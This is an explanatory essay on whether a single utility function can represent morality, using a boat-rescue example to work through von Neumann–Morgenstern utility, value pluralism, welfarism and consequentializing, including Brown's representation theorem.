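# Is there a single acceptable utility function for morality, and which factors should it contain?

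## What a moral utility function is, and what "single" could mean

A utility function assigns a number to each option or outcome, with higher numbers for better or more choiceworthy ones. Economists and decision theorists use such functions to describe what people prefer. Moral philosophers ask whether a function could also represent a whole moral view by ranking options according to the considerations that matter. The number can reflect any morally relevant factor, not just happiness. A morally relevant factor is any feature of an option or its circumstances that counts for or against choosing it, such as saving a life or breaking a promise. Philosophers disagree about which factors belong in the function, how they combine, and whether any single function could represent a whole moral view.

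A rescue example illustrates these disputes. A coordinator has one boat, which can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers both. Five strangers are on one rock and one person is on the other. Earlier that day, she promised the one person help. She can send the boat to the five, send it to the one, or draw lots between the rocks, which gives each of the six an even chance of living. The factors are lives, the promise and fairness.

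Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, discussed a similar choice with a scarce drug instead of a boat, where five people each need a fifth of the supply and one person needs all of it. Taurek rejected the view, obvious to many people, that the five should get the drug. Without a special obligation, such as a prior contract with the one person, he would flip a coin, even with fifty people on one side.

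### Order and distance

Suppose the coordinator thinks that saving the five is best, drawing lots next best, and saving the one person worst. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and −7. A function is ordinal if its numbers represent only the order of the options. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) that an ordinal function can represent a ranking of finitely many options exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. A complete ranking compares every pair of options. In a transitive ranking, whenever A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, A also ranks at least as high as C.

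Ranking outcomes from worst to best is not enough when the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one gamble yields outcomes numbered 2 or 4 with equal probability, and another yields outcomes numbered 0 or 5 with equal probability. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If we renumber the best outcome from 5 to 10, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but the averages become 3 and 5, and the second gamble looks better. A coordinator who has to weigh a risky launch against a safe one therefore needs a cardinal function, which is one where the sizes of the differences between the numbers are meaningful.

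Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed deriving such numbers from judgements about gambles. If "nobody saved" has the value 0 and "five saved" has the value 1, the value of saving the one person is the chance of saving the five, with nobody saved otherwise, that would be exactly as good as saving the one for certain. A coordinator who cares only about the expected number of survivors will answer one in five. A coordinator who also gives weight to the promise will give a higher chance, perhaps three in four, so saving the one person has the value 3/4 on her scale.

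The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. If she had started with 1 and 5, the promised rescue would have come out at 4, which is still three-quarters of the way between them. Multiplying every number by a positive constant and then adding a constant (here, multiplying by four and adding one) changes the scale but not any comparison of expected utility. It does not preserve statements such as "this option is twice as good as that one", so those statements have no meaning on a cardinal function unless someone can argue for a natural zero.

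### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The procedure with the gambles takes for granted that a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which assumptions about a ranking of gambles, or lotteries, would justify this. There are four:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
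- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then swapping A for B as one prize in a lottery, with everything else in it unchanged, never makes the lottery worse.

A ranking of all the lotteries over a finite set of outcomes satisfies these axioms if and only if it orders the lotteries by their expected utility under some function u on the outcomes. The expected utility of a lottery that gives outcome O₁ with probability p₁, outcome O₂ with probability p₂ and so on is p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … The function u is unique up to a change of scale.

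Von Neumann and Morgenstern were writing about a person's preferences. In *Ethics out of Economics*, the economist and philosopher John Broome (1999) pointed out that one can replace "is preferred to" with "is better than" throughout their theory, and every theorem still holds as long as betterness satisfies the axioms. Broome thinks it does so "fairly well, though not perfectly", and probably better than people's actual preferences do.

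The theorem yields numbers that represent a person's preferences, but it doesn't show that they measure her wellbeing. The two are easy to confuse, and Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, blames the word "utility", which economists use for both. If the numbers also measured wellbeing, one unit of benefit for certain would always be exactly as good for a person as an even chance of two units or none, so risk to her wellbeing could never be bad for her. Broome finds this substantive claim unattractive on its face.

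Kenneth Arrow argued in 1951, in a passage Broome quotes, that the convenience of von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale gives it no special ethical standing. One could use the square of that scale instead and say that people maximise the expected square root of their utility, and the behaviour described would be identical. The economist John Harsanyi took the opposite view and treated the numbers as measures of how much people's needs and interests matter to them. Broome thinks the vocabulary misled Harsanyi, but says Harsanyi's own work contains a much better argument for the same conclusion.

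The numbers also can't be used to compare one person with another. Two people may rank every lottery the same way, so that the same function fits both, even though one finds the top option wonderful and the other finds it merely the least bad. The coordinator could know the utility function of everyone on the rocks and still not know who would benefit most from being rescued.

The theorem also leaves open whether a moral ranking must satisfy the axioms, each of which has critics. Steele and Stefánsson think it questionable that anyone should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, as completeness requires. Anyone who holds that a modest gain never justifies risking a certain horror, however small the chance, violates continuity.

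In the boat case, if drawing lots is just an even gamble between the two rescues, independence implies that the draw is no better than the better rescue. If saving the five has utility 1 and saving the promised person has utility 3/4, the draw has utility 7/8. But someone who cares about fairness may well think the draw is the best option, since it treats all six people alike. To hold that view and keep independence, she has to describe the outcomes more finely, so that "five saved after a fair draw" is a different outcome from "five saved because the coordinator picked them". The value of fairness is then part of the outcomes, and the draw is no longer a mixture of the two plain rescues.

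People also depart from independence when fairness is not at issue. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, there are a hundred tickets, and most people would rather have $2,400 whichever ticket comes up than a lottery with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 for $2,400 and one for nothing. If the $2,400 prize is then removed from the same 66 tickets in both options, many of them switch and prefer 33 tickets for $2,500 to 34 for $2,400. The two choices differ only in a prize that both options share, so independence implies that the preference should not change. People who switch explain that leaving with nothing is worse when they could have had the money for certain. Whether that makes them irrational is still disputed, and the same dispute would arise for a moral theory that gives weight to the contrast between what happens and what could have happened.

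Transitivity looks like the safest axiom, and Broome regards it as part of what "better than" means. But Taurek's view seems to conflict with it. Suppose that saving one person is exactly as good as saving five others and, since numbers do not count, exactly as good as saving those five and a sixth person. By transitivity, saving the five is then as good as saving all six. Yet saving the sixth person as well is better for that person and worse for nobody. Some philosophers think that Taurek can avoid the conflict. Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, argues that he cannot, but that his view can be kept without transitivity if value depends on context or has several dimensions. A defender of Taurek who accepts this gives up an ordinary utility function as well as transitivity.

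### What is good and what is permissible

A ranking of outcomes from better to worse does not by itself determine what the coordinator may do. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, separate theories of how good things are from theories of which actions are permissible. A theory of permissibility sorts the options in every choice an agent might face into permissible and impermissible ones. Consequentialists, including utilitarians, hold that an action is permissible if and only if it brings about the best consequences available. Others may agree that five survivors would be the better outcome but still insist that the coordinator must keep her word.

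Broome gives an example, involving no promise, in which the better outcome may not be the one that ought to happen. Farmers on both sides of a river expect a flood that will ruin one side and leave the other rich. Flood works would keep everyone modestly prosperous, and Broome stipulates that this is the better result. But each farmer is confident that the flood will ruin the other side, so they all vote against the works. Broome is inclined to think that the works should then not go ahead, because a unanimous democratic decision settles what ought to happen. He sees no contradiction between this and his view that the works would be better.

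What is fair can also differ from what is permissible. On Broome's account, giving people with equal claims to a good the same amount of it is perfectly fair, even if that amount is nothing. If the six people on the rocks have equal claims, leaving the boat in harbour would be perfectly fair. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* concludes from such cases that fairness is one aspect of how people ought to act, and that sometimes they ought to do what is unfair.

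A moral utility function might rank outcomes by how good they are, or it might rank options by how choiceworthy they are, taking into account the promise and the fairness of the procedure. Someone who rejects the coordinator's function because it leaves out promises may still accept it as an account of which outcomes are better.

### Three questions in one

The question whether morality has a single utility function runs together three questions that need separate answers.

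One question is whether any function reproduces the verdicts of a single moral theory. Dietrich and List look for a ranking such that, in every choice, the permissible options are exactly the highest-ranked of those available. They show that some reasonable theories have no such ranking unless each option's description includes the whole situation. A ranking then fits trivially, because no option appears in two different choices.

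A moral utility function is never strictly unique, because changing its scale always produces another that works equally well. If only the order of the options matters, any change to the numbers that keeps the order also works. These differences are harmless, but it is more serious when functions built from different factors give the same verdicts. For example, one rescue coordinator might go to the person she promised to help because promises bind, while another goes because a rescue service that breaks its word will lose the public's trust, and people will die as a result. If their accounts agreed about every possible choice, we couldn't use verdicts to decide between them, though the coordinators would still disagree about why the choice was right. Dietrich and List compare this to rival scientific theories that fit all the same observations. A canonical function would have a better claim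 than any rival to be the right representation, ignoring changes of scale.

*Is there one function that people with different moral views should accept?* Even if every theory has its own canonical function, those functions might conflict. The fact that a view can be expressed as a utility function is no reason to hold it. Showing that everyone should accept the same function requires an argument about which moral view is correct, or about how people who disagree should settle on a common rule.

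### Four different sources of trouble

Doubts about a single function usually start from one of four observations: there are many values, people disagree, nobody can be sure which moral theory is true, and some options are difficult or impossible to compare. Each of these can arise in the boat example without the other three.

People can recognise several separate values and still have one utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* describes the issue as whether apparently different values all reduce to one "supervalue", and says that someone who denies this need not be a relativist. Suppose everyone at the rescue station is certain that lives, promises and fairness matter separately, and agrees that keeping the promise is worth two lives and holding a fair draw is worth half a life. Saving the five then scores 5, and saving the one person, which keeps the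 promise, scores 3. The draw scores 4.5, made up of 3 for the average number of survivors, 1 for the even chance of keeping the promise, and 0.5 for fairness.

Two officers share the night shift. One thinks only the number of survivors matters and would send the boat to the five. The other thinks only equal chances matter and would draw lots. Neither has doubts, each believes in a single value, and each can rank all three options, but they disagree about the ranking.

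*Moral uncertainty.* Now everyone at the station gives a credence (a degree of belief) of 60% to the theory that only survivors count and 40% to the theory that only promises count. They don't disagree with one another, and they know the tide, the boat and the distances, so no ordinary fact is in doubt. Each theory contains one value and ranks every option, but the people at the station lack a way to act on two theories at once.

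*Incommensurability.* Two options are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Suppose the whole station is sure that only the loss each person suffers in dying matters, and shares Taurek's doubt that such losses add up across people. They judge that saving the five is neither better nor worse than saving the one. Then they notice another survivor on the larger rock. They think saving six there would be better than saving five, but still not better than saving the one. So they cannot consistently regard the original options as equally good, because then saving six would be better than saving the one. Giving each option a single number cannot represent their judgement, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

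## Which considerations count as morally relevant

The rescue coordinator gave weight to lives, a promise and fairness. One critic might drop the promise from her list, arguing that keeping a promise matters only for the good it does people. Another might add what the people on the rocks have a right to.

Philosophers disagree about which factors have basic value, meaning value that doesn't come from the value of their parts or of anything they lead to. Money has only instrumental value, because it matters only for what it brings. A good life is not just a means to something else, but its goodness comes from things in it, such as friendships and pleasures. The philosopher Chris Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, calls the value of such a life derivative. Anyone building a utility function needs to separate basic factors from derivative ones, because adding them together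 counts the same value twice. W. D. Ross, a British moral philosopher of the early twentieth century, left the enjoyment of beauty off his list of basic goods for this reason. He thought it was a blend of pleasure and insight, and he had already listed pleasure and knowledge.

Monists think there is one basic value, and pluralists think there are several that do not reduce to one. To tell the two views apart, Heathwood asks what makes each good thing good. The pleasure of drinking coffee differs from the pleasure of finishing a logic proof, but hedonism is monist because it says both are good for the same reason, that they are pleasant. Someone who thinks pleasure and knowledge are both basic values has to give two explanations. She can't reduce them to one by inventing the property of "being either pleasure or knowledge", since the coffee is good because it is pleasant, not because it has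 that invented property.

### What makes a life go well

Hedonists hold that only pleasure ultimately makes a life better for the person living it, and only pain makes it worse. The best-known objection uses Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give a person convincing and pleasant illusions for the rest of her life. Many people think such a life would be worse than a normal one, even if it were more pleasant.

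Desire theorists think a life goes better when the person gets what she wants, and most people want to do things, not merely seem to do them. This view also fits Peter Railton's claim from the 1980s that nothing can be good for someone if it wouldn't appeal to her at all even if she were rational and well informed. But people sometimes want things that are bad for them, or want things because of a mistake, so many desire theorists count only informed desires.

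The economist Amartya Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, objects to both views. He describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but has been made content by religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen doesn't believe that this person is doing well. Against desire theorists, he argues that "I desire it because I value it" makes better sense than "I value it because I desire it". Desire usually results from valuing something, so it can't be what gives the thing its value.

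Those who find such cases convincing often turn to an objective list of things that make a life good whether or not the person wants them. James Griffin's list has accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations. Martha Nussbaum's is longer and includes health, bodily integrity and play. Supporters of such lists argue that a loving relationship seems good for people because of the love in it, not because they have a favourable attitude to it. The difficulty, which Railton found hard to accept, is that an item on the list may not benefit a person who doesn't care about it. Perfectionists offer a similar list but explain every item as the development of traits that are essential to human beings or distinctive of them, which makes them monists by Heathwood's test.

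Even someone who cares only about pleasure may have several values. Sen suggests that it may be a mistake to treat pleasure as one uniform quantity, and that at best it is a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each component. Suppose the components are bodily comfort and intellectual enjoyment. A life that scores (5, 3) is better than one that scores (4, 3), because it is higher on one component and no lower on the other. Sen calls this ranking a dominance ordering. It doesn't rank (5, 1) against (2, 4), and to compare those lives we would have to decide how much each component matters. Sen has likewise suggested that fulfilling different sorts of desire may have different sorts of value.

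### Sen's test: what a theory leaves out

A theory of welfare is an account of what makes a life good for the person living it. Welfarists judge outcomes by welfare alone. *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) defines welfarism as the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the utilities of the people in it. Utilitarians are welfarists who add the utilities up, but a welfarist could instead consider only the utility of the person who is worst off.

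The economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson argue for welfarism in *In Defense of Welfarism* (2002) on the grounds that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person. Otherwise, they say, we might recommend changes that are empty gestures. Suppose each person is as well off in outcome X as in outcome Y. Then neither outcome is better than the other, because neither is better for anyone. If the ranking is complete, they must be equally good.

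Blackorby and colleagues then add two assumptions. The method of ranking must work for every possible combination of welfare levels and other facts, and the ranking of two outcomes must depend only on facts about those two. If we change the other facts about any two outcomes X and Y, such as whether there is a free press, but keep everyone's welfare the same, we get two new outcomes, X\* and Y\*. X is as good as X\*, and Y is as good as Y\*, because the welfare levels match. So X must compare with Y as X\* compares with Y\*, which means that whether there is a free press makes no difference to the ranking.

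The proof is valid, but anyone who thinks that rights or liberty matter in themselves will reject the idea it starts from. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, treat a moral principle as a requirement to exclude certain kinds of information. We can then test a principle by describing two situations that differ only in what it excludes and asking whether we are willing to rank them equally.

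One of their examples involves a Mr A, who strongly wants a Ms B not to read a certain book. We can build a pair of situations from it. In the first, Ms B may read whatever she likes. Mr A's welfare is 10 after a good week's fishing, and Ms B's is 5 because she has had a bad cold. In the second, the town council has forbidden Ms B to read the book. Mr A hasn't been fishing, but his delight at the ban brings his welfare to 10. Ms B is in good health, but her frustration brings hers down to 5. A welfarist function depends only on the two welfare levels, which are the same in both situations, so it must give both the same value. Anyone who thinks the first is even slightly better needs another factor, such as Ms B's liberty or the source of Mr A's pleasure.

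Rawls held that pleasure in other people's lesser liberty is wrong in itself. Sen points out that the case against welfarism needs only the weaker claim that this pleasure counts for less than an equally intense pleasure in food or work.

Welfarists have two replies. One is to include liberty in welfare. Blackorby and colleagues say that their axioms would be much less appealing without an account of wellbeing that covers every aspect of a good life. If liberty is one aspect, the ban makes Ms B's welfare lower than the number assigned to her. But we could then improve her week in other ways until the levels match again, and some people would still object to the ban. Sen adds that some claims are not about wellbeing at all. A woman who demands the same pay as the men doing her job can argue that she does the same work, without claiming that her life is going worse than theirs.

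The other reply is that liberty matters because of its effects. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1981), in *Welfarism*, argues that principles such as the rule against torture and the protection of liberty rest on long-term welfare. On this view, we dislike the second situation because bans like the one in the example usually do harm, and we can't easily ignore that even when we are told there are no further effects. Sen doubts that such principles matter only for their effects, given the part they have played in social movements. That role is good evidence that people treat the principles as basic, but people could be wrong about that, so the example doesn't refute a welfarist who accepts Ng's explanation.

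The test also applies to other theories, such as Rawls's, which judges how well off people are by their "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities and income. Suppose two people have the same primary goods, but one has a disability and needs more money to get around. A ranking based on primary goods treats them as equally well off. Sen thinks this is a mistake, and that we should also look at what people can do with their goods.

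### Duties and rights

Ross's pluralism covered duties as well as goods. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he listed what he called prima facie duties, each of which settles what a person ought to do unless a weightier one opposes it:

- fidelity, which includes keeping promises and telling the truth
- reparation for wrongs one has done
- gratitude for what others have done for one
- justice, which he understood as distributing happiness according to merit
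- beneficence, or making others better off
- self-improvement
- not harming others

Ross thought that no common feature explains all these duties, and he didn't claim that the list was complete. In the boat case, fidelity favours the one person and beneficence favours the five. The fairness of drawing lots fits the list less easily, because nobody on the rocks has shown more merit than anyone else. A coordinator who cares about the draw may have to add an eighth duty.

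The list doesn't name rights, though some of its duties protect them. Nozick treated rights as constraints. If a fisherman owns the nearest boat and refuses to lend it, the coordinator may not take it, nor may she weigh his right against the lives she could save. Sen and Williams describe another approach, which counts respect for rights as a good feature of outcomes and violations as a bad one. Taking the boat would then count against the rescue, but saving five people could outweigh it. On both approaches, different people's rights remain separate considerations rather than merging into one quantity like total utility.

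### Is there one property of goodness?

A person can hold that many things are good and still think that goodness is a single property, as G. E. Moore did in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He counted personal affection and the appreciation of beauty among the greatest goods, but thought that all good things share one simple, indefinable property, which they have in different amounts.

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that there is no property of being simply good, because all goodness is goodness in some way. A fountain pen is good in one way and a logic book in another. Moore had given "Books are good" as an example of a possible but false answer to the question of what is good, since some books are very bad. Thomson replied that a book can be bad to read, bad for teaching or bad for children, but that it makes no sense to call it just plain bad. She also thought that "good in one way or another"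 does not name an interesting property, because the ways have nothing in common.

Her examples are more convincing for books and pens than for outcomes. People do say that it's a good thing the forest didn't burn down, and Heathwood takes such remarks to be about what is simply good. He separates them from judgements such as "this is a good umbrella", which are not the subject of the dispute about value.

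The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "foundational pluralism" for views like Thomson's, on which there are several values at the most basic level. Non-foundational pluralists accept several values in everyday choices but explain them all by one deeper value. The entry classes Moore as a foundational monist because he believed in one property of goodness. Heathwood counts him as a pluralist about which things are good, because he thought several kinds of thing have basic value. Both descriptions are correct because they answer different questions. If Moore was right, a utility function could have many factors and its numbers could still measure how much goodness an outcome contains. If Thomson was right, there is no such amount to measure, and the numbers would have to represent something else, such as how strongly an agent's reasons support each option.

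### The case for several values

Ross argued for several basic goods by comparing imaginary universes. In one pair, both universes contain the same amount of pleasure, but everyone in one is virtuous and everyone in the other is vicious. The virtuous universe seems better, and the difference can't be due to pleasure, so virtue must have value of its own. In another pair, both universes contain the same amount of virtue, but one has widespread pleasure and the other widespread pain. The pleasant universe seems better, and the difference can't be due to virtue. If both judgements are right, there are at least two basic goods.

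A monist can try to explain one of the judgements away. J. J. C. Smart suggested that people mistake reliable means for ends. Virtue so often relieves suffering that we may judge it valuable even in an example where it makes no difference to anyone's pleasure. Roger Crisp argued that evolution may have favoured believing that certain things have basic value, whether or not they do. But Heathwood warns that explanations of this kind could undermine every judgement about value, including the judgement that pleasure is good, so the monist needs a reason to trust that judgement and not the others.

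Other pluralists, including Christine Swanton and Elizabeth Anderson, point out that people respond to valuable things in different ways, respecting some, loving others and trying to produce more of still others. If there were only one kind of value, it seems that only differences in its amount could justify different responses. Anderson gives the example of parents, who don't love an "aggregate child collective" whose total value they could raise by sacrificing one child for another. A monist can reply that parents who thought this way would make their children miserable, so even someone who thinks only happiness is valuable should want parents to love each child separately.

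The argument from regret, which Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams developed, has three premises:

1. After choosing the better of two options, a person can reasonably regret losing the other.
2. This regret is reasonable only if the rejected option offered something of value that the chosen one doesn't make up for.
3. If there is only one value, the better option makes up for everything of value in the worse one.

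People can regret what they gave up even when they chose the better option, which implies that there is more than one value. In Stocker's example, a person chooses between lying on a beach and discussing philosophy. Even if the beach would give her the better day, she may be sorry to miss what she would have learned from the discussion. But someone who chooses a large chocolate milkshake over a medium one has nothing to regret, because the medium one offers nothing that the large one lacks.

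Thomas Hurka rejects the third premise. Suppose only pleasure matters, and an agent can give ten units to one person or five to another. Giving the ten is better, but the other person gets nothing, and the agent can reasonably be sorry about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this isn't a moral loss by the monist's standards, because only the amount of pleasure matters morally, not who gets it. Hurka may therefore have explained why people feel regret, but not why they feel specifically moral regret.

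Heathwood raises a different problem. Regret seems just as reasonable when the choice is between the pleasure of the beach and the pleasure of the discussion, although only pleasure is at stake. An ordinary pluralist will say that the two options offer different kinds of good thing, but a hedonist can say this too, since the pleasures are so different. If that difference isn't enough to justify regret for the hedonist, it isn't enough for the pluralist either. The argument from regret therefore supports only a more radical pluralism, on which each good has its own kind of value.

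One could also reject the first premise and say that what we reasonably regret is being unable to have both options. But the person with the large milkshake can't have both either, and she isn't tempted to regret missing the medium one.

The boat case gives pluralists a better example than the beach. If the coordinator saves the five, she may think she owes the sixth person's family an apology for breaking her word. She wouldn't owe it if she had promised nothing, even though the same person would have died. A utilitarian can answer that people who feel bound to apologise are more likely to keep their promises, which does good in the long run. This is Ng's strategy again, and it is only as convincing here as it was for liberty.

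### The case for one value

Monists argue that their view explains more. They ask why Griffin's list of five goods includes accomplishment and understanding but not virtue or self-respect. Without a reason, the theory leaves the selection unexplained. If there is a reason, it seems to be a single feature that makes all five things good, and the list becomes a form of monism.

Patricia Marino replies that an explanation with fewer principles isn't always a better one. If there are several values, the correct explanation will mention several. Pluralists can also ask monists why pleasure, or whatever else they have chosen, is the only good. Heathwood doubts that monists can answer this any more easily than pluralists can explain their list. If they can't, a shorter list gives monists no advantage in explanation.

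In the other main argument, a monist may say that people can compare pleasure with understanding only because both contain some amount of a third thing. Williams called this assumption "utterly baseless". People weigh the beauty of a building against its cost without supposing that beauty and money are both forms of something else. Some comparisons between different goods are also very easy, such as judging that understanding Einstein's theory of relativity is better than enjoying one lick of a lollipop.

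These examples show that people make such comparisons, but not how. Stocker suggested comparing the beach and the discussion by asking which would make for a better day. Griffin said that we can rank different goods by how much they are worth to a life, and that any quantities come from this ranking. His scale would then resemble von Neumann and Morgenstern's, whose numbers summarise a ranking without measuring an ingredient that all the options share. Critics ask whether "worth to a life" is just a single value under another name. Griffin can answer that the ranking comes first, but he still has to say what makes one ranking more accurate than another.

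### Is the dispute about words?

The number of values a theory appears to contain depends partly on how they are named. A person who says that only wellbeing matters believes in at least three values if she uses "wellbeing" as a collective name for pleasure, health and achievement, even though she sounds like a monist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "friendship" may also cover several things, so a rule to respect friendship could be one principle or many.

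Asking what makes each thing good settles some of these cases but not all. John Stuart Mill held that intellectual pleasures are more valuable than bodily pleasures of the same intensity and duration. Sen reads him as a pluralist. Heathwood is inclined to count him as a monist, because both kinds of pleasure are good for the same reason, that they are pleasures. But that can't explain why one kind is better than the other, so Mill's theory seems to need a second explanation.

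Informed-desire theories are also hard to classify as having one source of value or several. If nothing limits which desires count, there is one source, but the theory implies that satisfying foolish desires is good. If the limits depend on how worthwhile the desired things are, the theory relies on other values too. Griffin, who held a theory of this kind, saw the danger that desire accounts become plausible only by ceasing to be desire accounts.

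Two sides have a real disagreement when they differ about what could make up for a loss. Suppose someone loses a friend and a drug gives her exactly as much pleasure as the friendship did. She has lost nothing that matters if friendship is good only because it is pleasant, but if friendship has basic value, she has lost something that matters, even if we call both pleasure and friendship "wellbeing".

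### Several values, one ranking

The rescue station had several values, but its agreed rates of exchange between lives, promises and fairness gave it a single utility function. Without such rates, its staff can still judge that saving five people and keeping a promise is better than either saving five and breaking it or saving four and keeping it. Sen and Williams observe that such comparisons always give a consistent ranking, though usually an incomplete one. The staff can't use this ranking to decide whether saving five and breaking the promise is better than saving one and keeping it.

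A rate of exchange between the two factors would complete the ranking, and so would a rule that puts one factor first and uses the other only to break ties. Pluralism leaves open whether there is a correct rule, and whether the value of one factor depends on the level of another. Sen and Williams also don't think rationality requires a complete ranking.

A utilitarian's utility function records people's total utility, a quantity that exists independently of the ranking. If the station does adopt a rule, the numbers in its function won't measure any such quantity. Sen and Williams see no reason why a moral ranking should have to follow one.

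## When a moral theory's verdicts can be written as one ranking

The rescue station turned its several values into one ranking by agreeing how many lives a promise was worth. Many moral theories have no such rates. They consist of rules, such as keeping promises or never killing an innocent person, that hold even when breaking them would do more good. To find a utility function for such a theory, we have to rewrite it as one that requires agents to bring about the best outcome and gives the same verdicts as the original. Philosophers call this consequentializing.

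### Turning rules into outcomes

The usual method is to include among an action's consequences whatever features of the action the theory treats as relevant. It comes from James Dreier's *Structures of normative theories* (1993), which Brown (2011) quotes in *Consequentialize This*.

Suppose a theory requires the coordinator to keep her promise to the one person unless breaking it would save many more lives. We would normally describe the outcome by who lives and who dies. The consequentializer adds the act itself, so one outcome becomes "five live, one dies, and the coordinator breaks her promise". The consequentializer then counts the broken promise as bad and gives it a weight that reproduces the theory's verdicts. If the theory permits breaking the promise to save five people but not to save three, a broken promise must be worse than the loss of two lives and no worse than the loss of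 four, because the one person dies if she breaks it. If the theory instead never permits breaking a promise, the ranking must compare outcomes on promises first and use lives only to break ties.

A more general method uses no weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* calls it the Footian Procedure, after the philosopher Philippa Foot. It ranks the outcome of every permissible act above the outcomes of the impermissible alternatives. For example, suppose a theory holds that people must do what God wills, and that God wills them to obey the Ten Commandments. The procedure then ranks outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment above outcomes in which she breaks one.

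Other people's promises complicate the recipe. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking his own. Common-sense morality forbids this. Yet if broken promises make an outcome worse, two should be worse than one. Consequentializers usually respond by giving Abe his own ranking, on which his breaking a promise is worse than two other people breaking theirs. They argue that people have a special responsibility for their own actions.

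Given such devices, Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that any plausible moral theory can be consequentialized. Dreier holds the same view, but the two had different motives. Dreier wanted to free common-sense morality from what he called a stigma. Its defenders seem to have to say that people should sometimes do less good than they could, which sounds paradoxical. They can avoid saying this if common-sense morality is itself a theory about producing the best outcome. Portmore wanted a better theory. He was attracted to the idea that it is never wrong to bring about the best outcome, but not to utilitarian verdicts, such as the verdict that people may kill an innocent person for a slight gain in total pleasure.

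In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), S. Andrew Schroeder points out that these two aims conflict. Dreier came to think that a theory and its consequentialized version are the same theory in different notation. If so, the consequentialized version can't be more attractive than the original, but Portmore needs it to be.

### Brown's theorem

Brown asked which sets of verdicts fit a single ranking. In his model, a world is a complete way things could go. A choice situation consists of an agent, i, and a finite, non-empty set of worlds, A, which are the outcomes of the acts open to that agent. Rᵢ(A) is the set of worlds in A that i is permitted to bring about. The verdicts maximize a ranking if, in every choice situation, the permissible worlds are exactly those that are at least as good as every alternative.

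Brown proves that a theory's verdicts maximize exactly one complete ranking of worlds, where rankings are transitive, if and only if they satisfy three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A) for any agents i and j. Everyone who faces the same set of worlds has the same permissible options.
- No moral dilemmas: Rᵢ(A) is never empty. Every choice includes at least one permissible option.
- Dominance: if x and y are both in A and both in B, and x is permissible in A while y is not, then y is not permissible in B. Once x has ruled out y in one choice, y is impermissible wherever x is available.

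A single ranking guarantees all three. The ranking is the same whoever is choosing. Every finite set of ranked options has at least one at the top. If x is at the top of a set and y is in the set but not at the top, x is better than y, so y can't be at the top of any set that contains x.

To prove the harder direction, we construct the ranking from choices between two worlds. A world x counts as at least as good as a world y if x is permissible when x and y are the only options. This ranking is complete because at least one of the two is always permissible.

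To show that it is transitive, suppose x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, but x is not at least as good as z. Then only z is permissible in a choice between x and z, so by dominance x is impermissible in a choice among all three. If y were permissible in that choice, dominance would make x impermissible against y alone, which contradicts the assumption. So y is impermissible too. If z were permissible, y would by the same reasoning be impermissible against z alone, which also contradicts the assumption. That leaves no permissible option among the three, which the second condition excludes.

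The ranking also gives the right verdicts in choices among more than two options. If some option in a larger set beats x in a pairwise choice, dominance makes x impermissible in the larger set, so if x is permissible there, nothing in the set beats it. If x is impermissible in the larger set, some other option y is permissible, and dominance makes x lose to y in a choice between the two. Agent neutrality extends the ranking from one agent to everyone.

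The verdicts cannot also maximize a second ranking. If two rankings differ, then for some worlds x and y, x is at least as good as y on one ranking but not on the other. The rankings then imply different verdicts about whether x is permissible when x and y are the only options.

The proof assumes that any agent could face any finite set of worlds. Brown admits that this is unrealistic, since nobody can choose a world in which she never existed. If we allowed only realistic choices, two agents might never face the same set of worlds, and agent neutrality would then rule out nothing.

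The theorem also gives only an order, and only for acts whose outcomes are certain. Moral philosophers who work with risk need more than that, and some consequentialize for this reason alone. Seth Lazar does so to apply decision theory to a non-consequentialist theory when the facts are uncertain. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele ask how a believer in duties would rank an act with an even chance of fulfilling an obligation or doing something morally neutral. Schroeder replies that the question makes no sense for some believers in duties. A Kantian may judge an act by the principle on which the agent acts, and the agent has either acted on the required principle or not, whatever the odds.

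### One ranking for each person

Rules about a person's own conduct violate agent neutrality. Suppose that in one world Abe keeps his promise and Bert breaks his, and in another Abe breaks his and Bert keeps his. Under common-sense morality, Abe should pick the first world if he has to choose between them, and Bert should pick the second, so no single ranking can fit both verdicts. Special duties to one's own children or friends raise the same problem, as do Nozick's constraints, which forbid killing one innocent person even to stop someone else from killing two.

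The natural reply is to let value be relative to the agent. Dreier finds it plausible that one parent should prefer the safety of her own children and another parent the safety of his. Brown compares this to a race, where both runners have the same goal, winning, although only one can achieve it. Similarly, Abe and Bert might both be trying to bring about what is best relative to the person choosing.

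In his model, Brown ranks pairs, each made up of a world and a person. Abe's choices depend only on how the pairs containing Abe compare with one another, and Bert's depend only on the pairs containing Bert, so no choice depends on how one of Abe's pairs compares with one of Bert's. We could therefore move all of Abe's pairs above or below Bert's without changing any verdict. If the verdicts maximize one ranking of pairs, they maximize many, so they don't determine a single thing for everyone to maximize.

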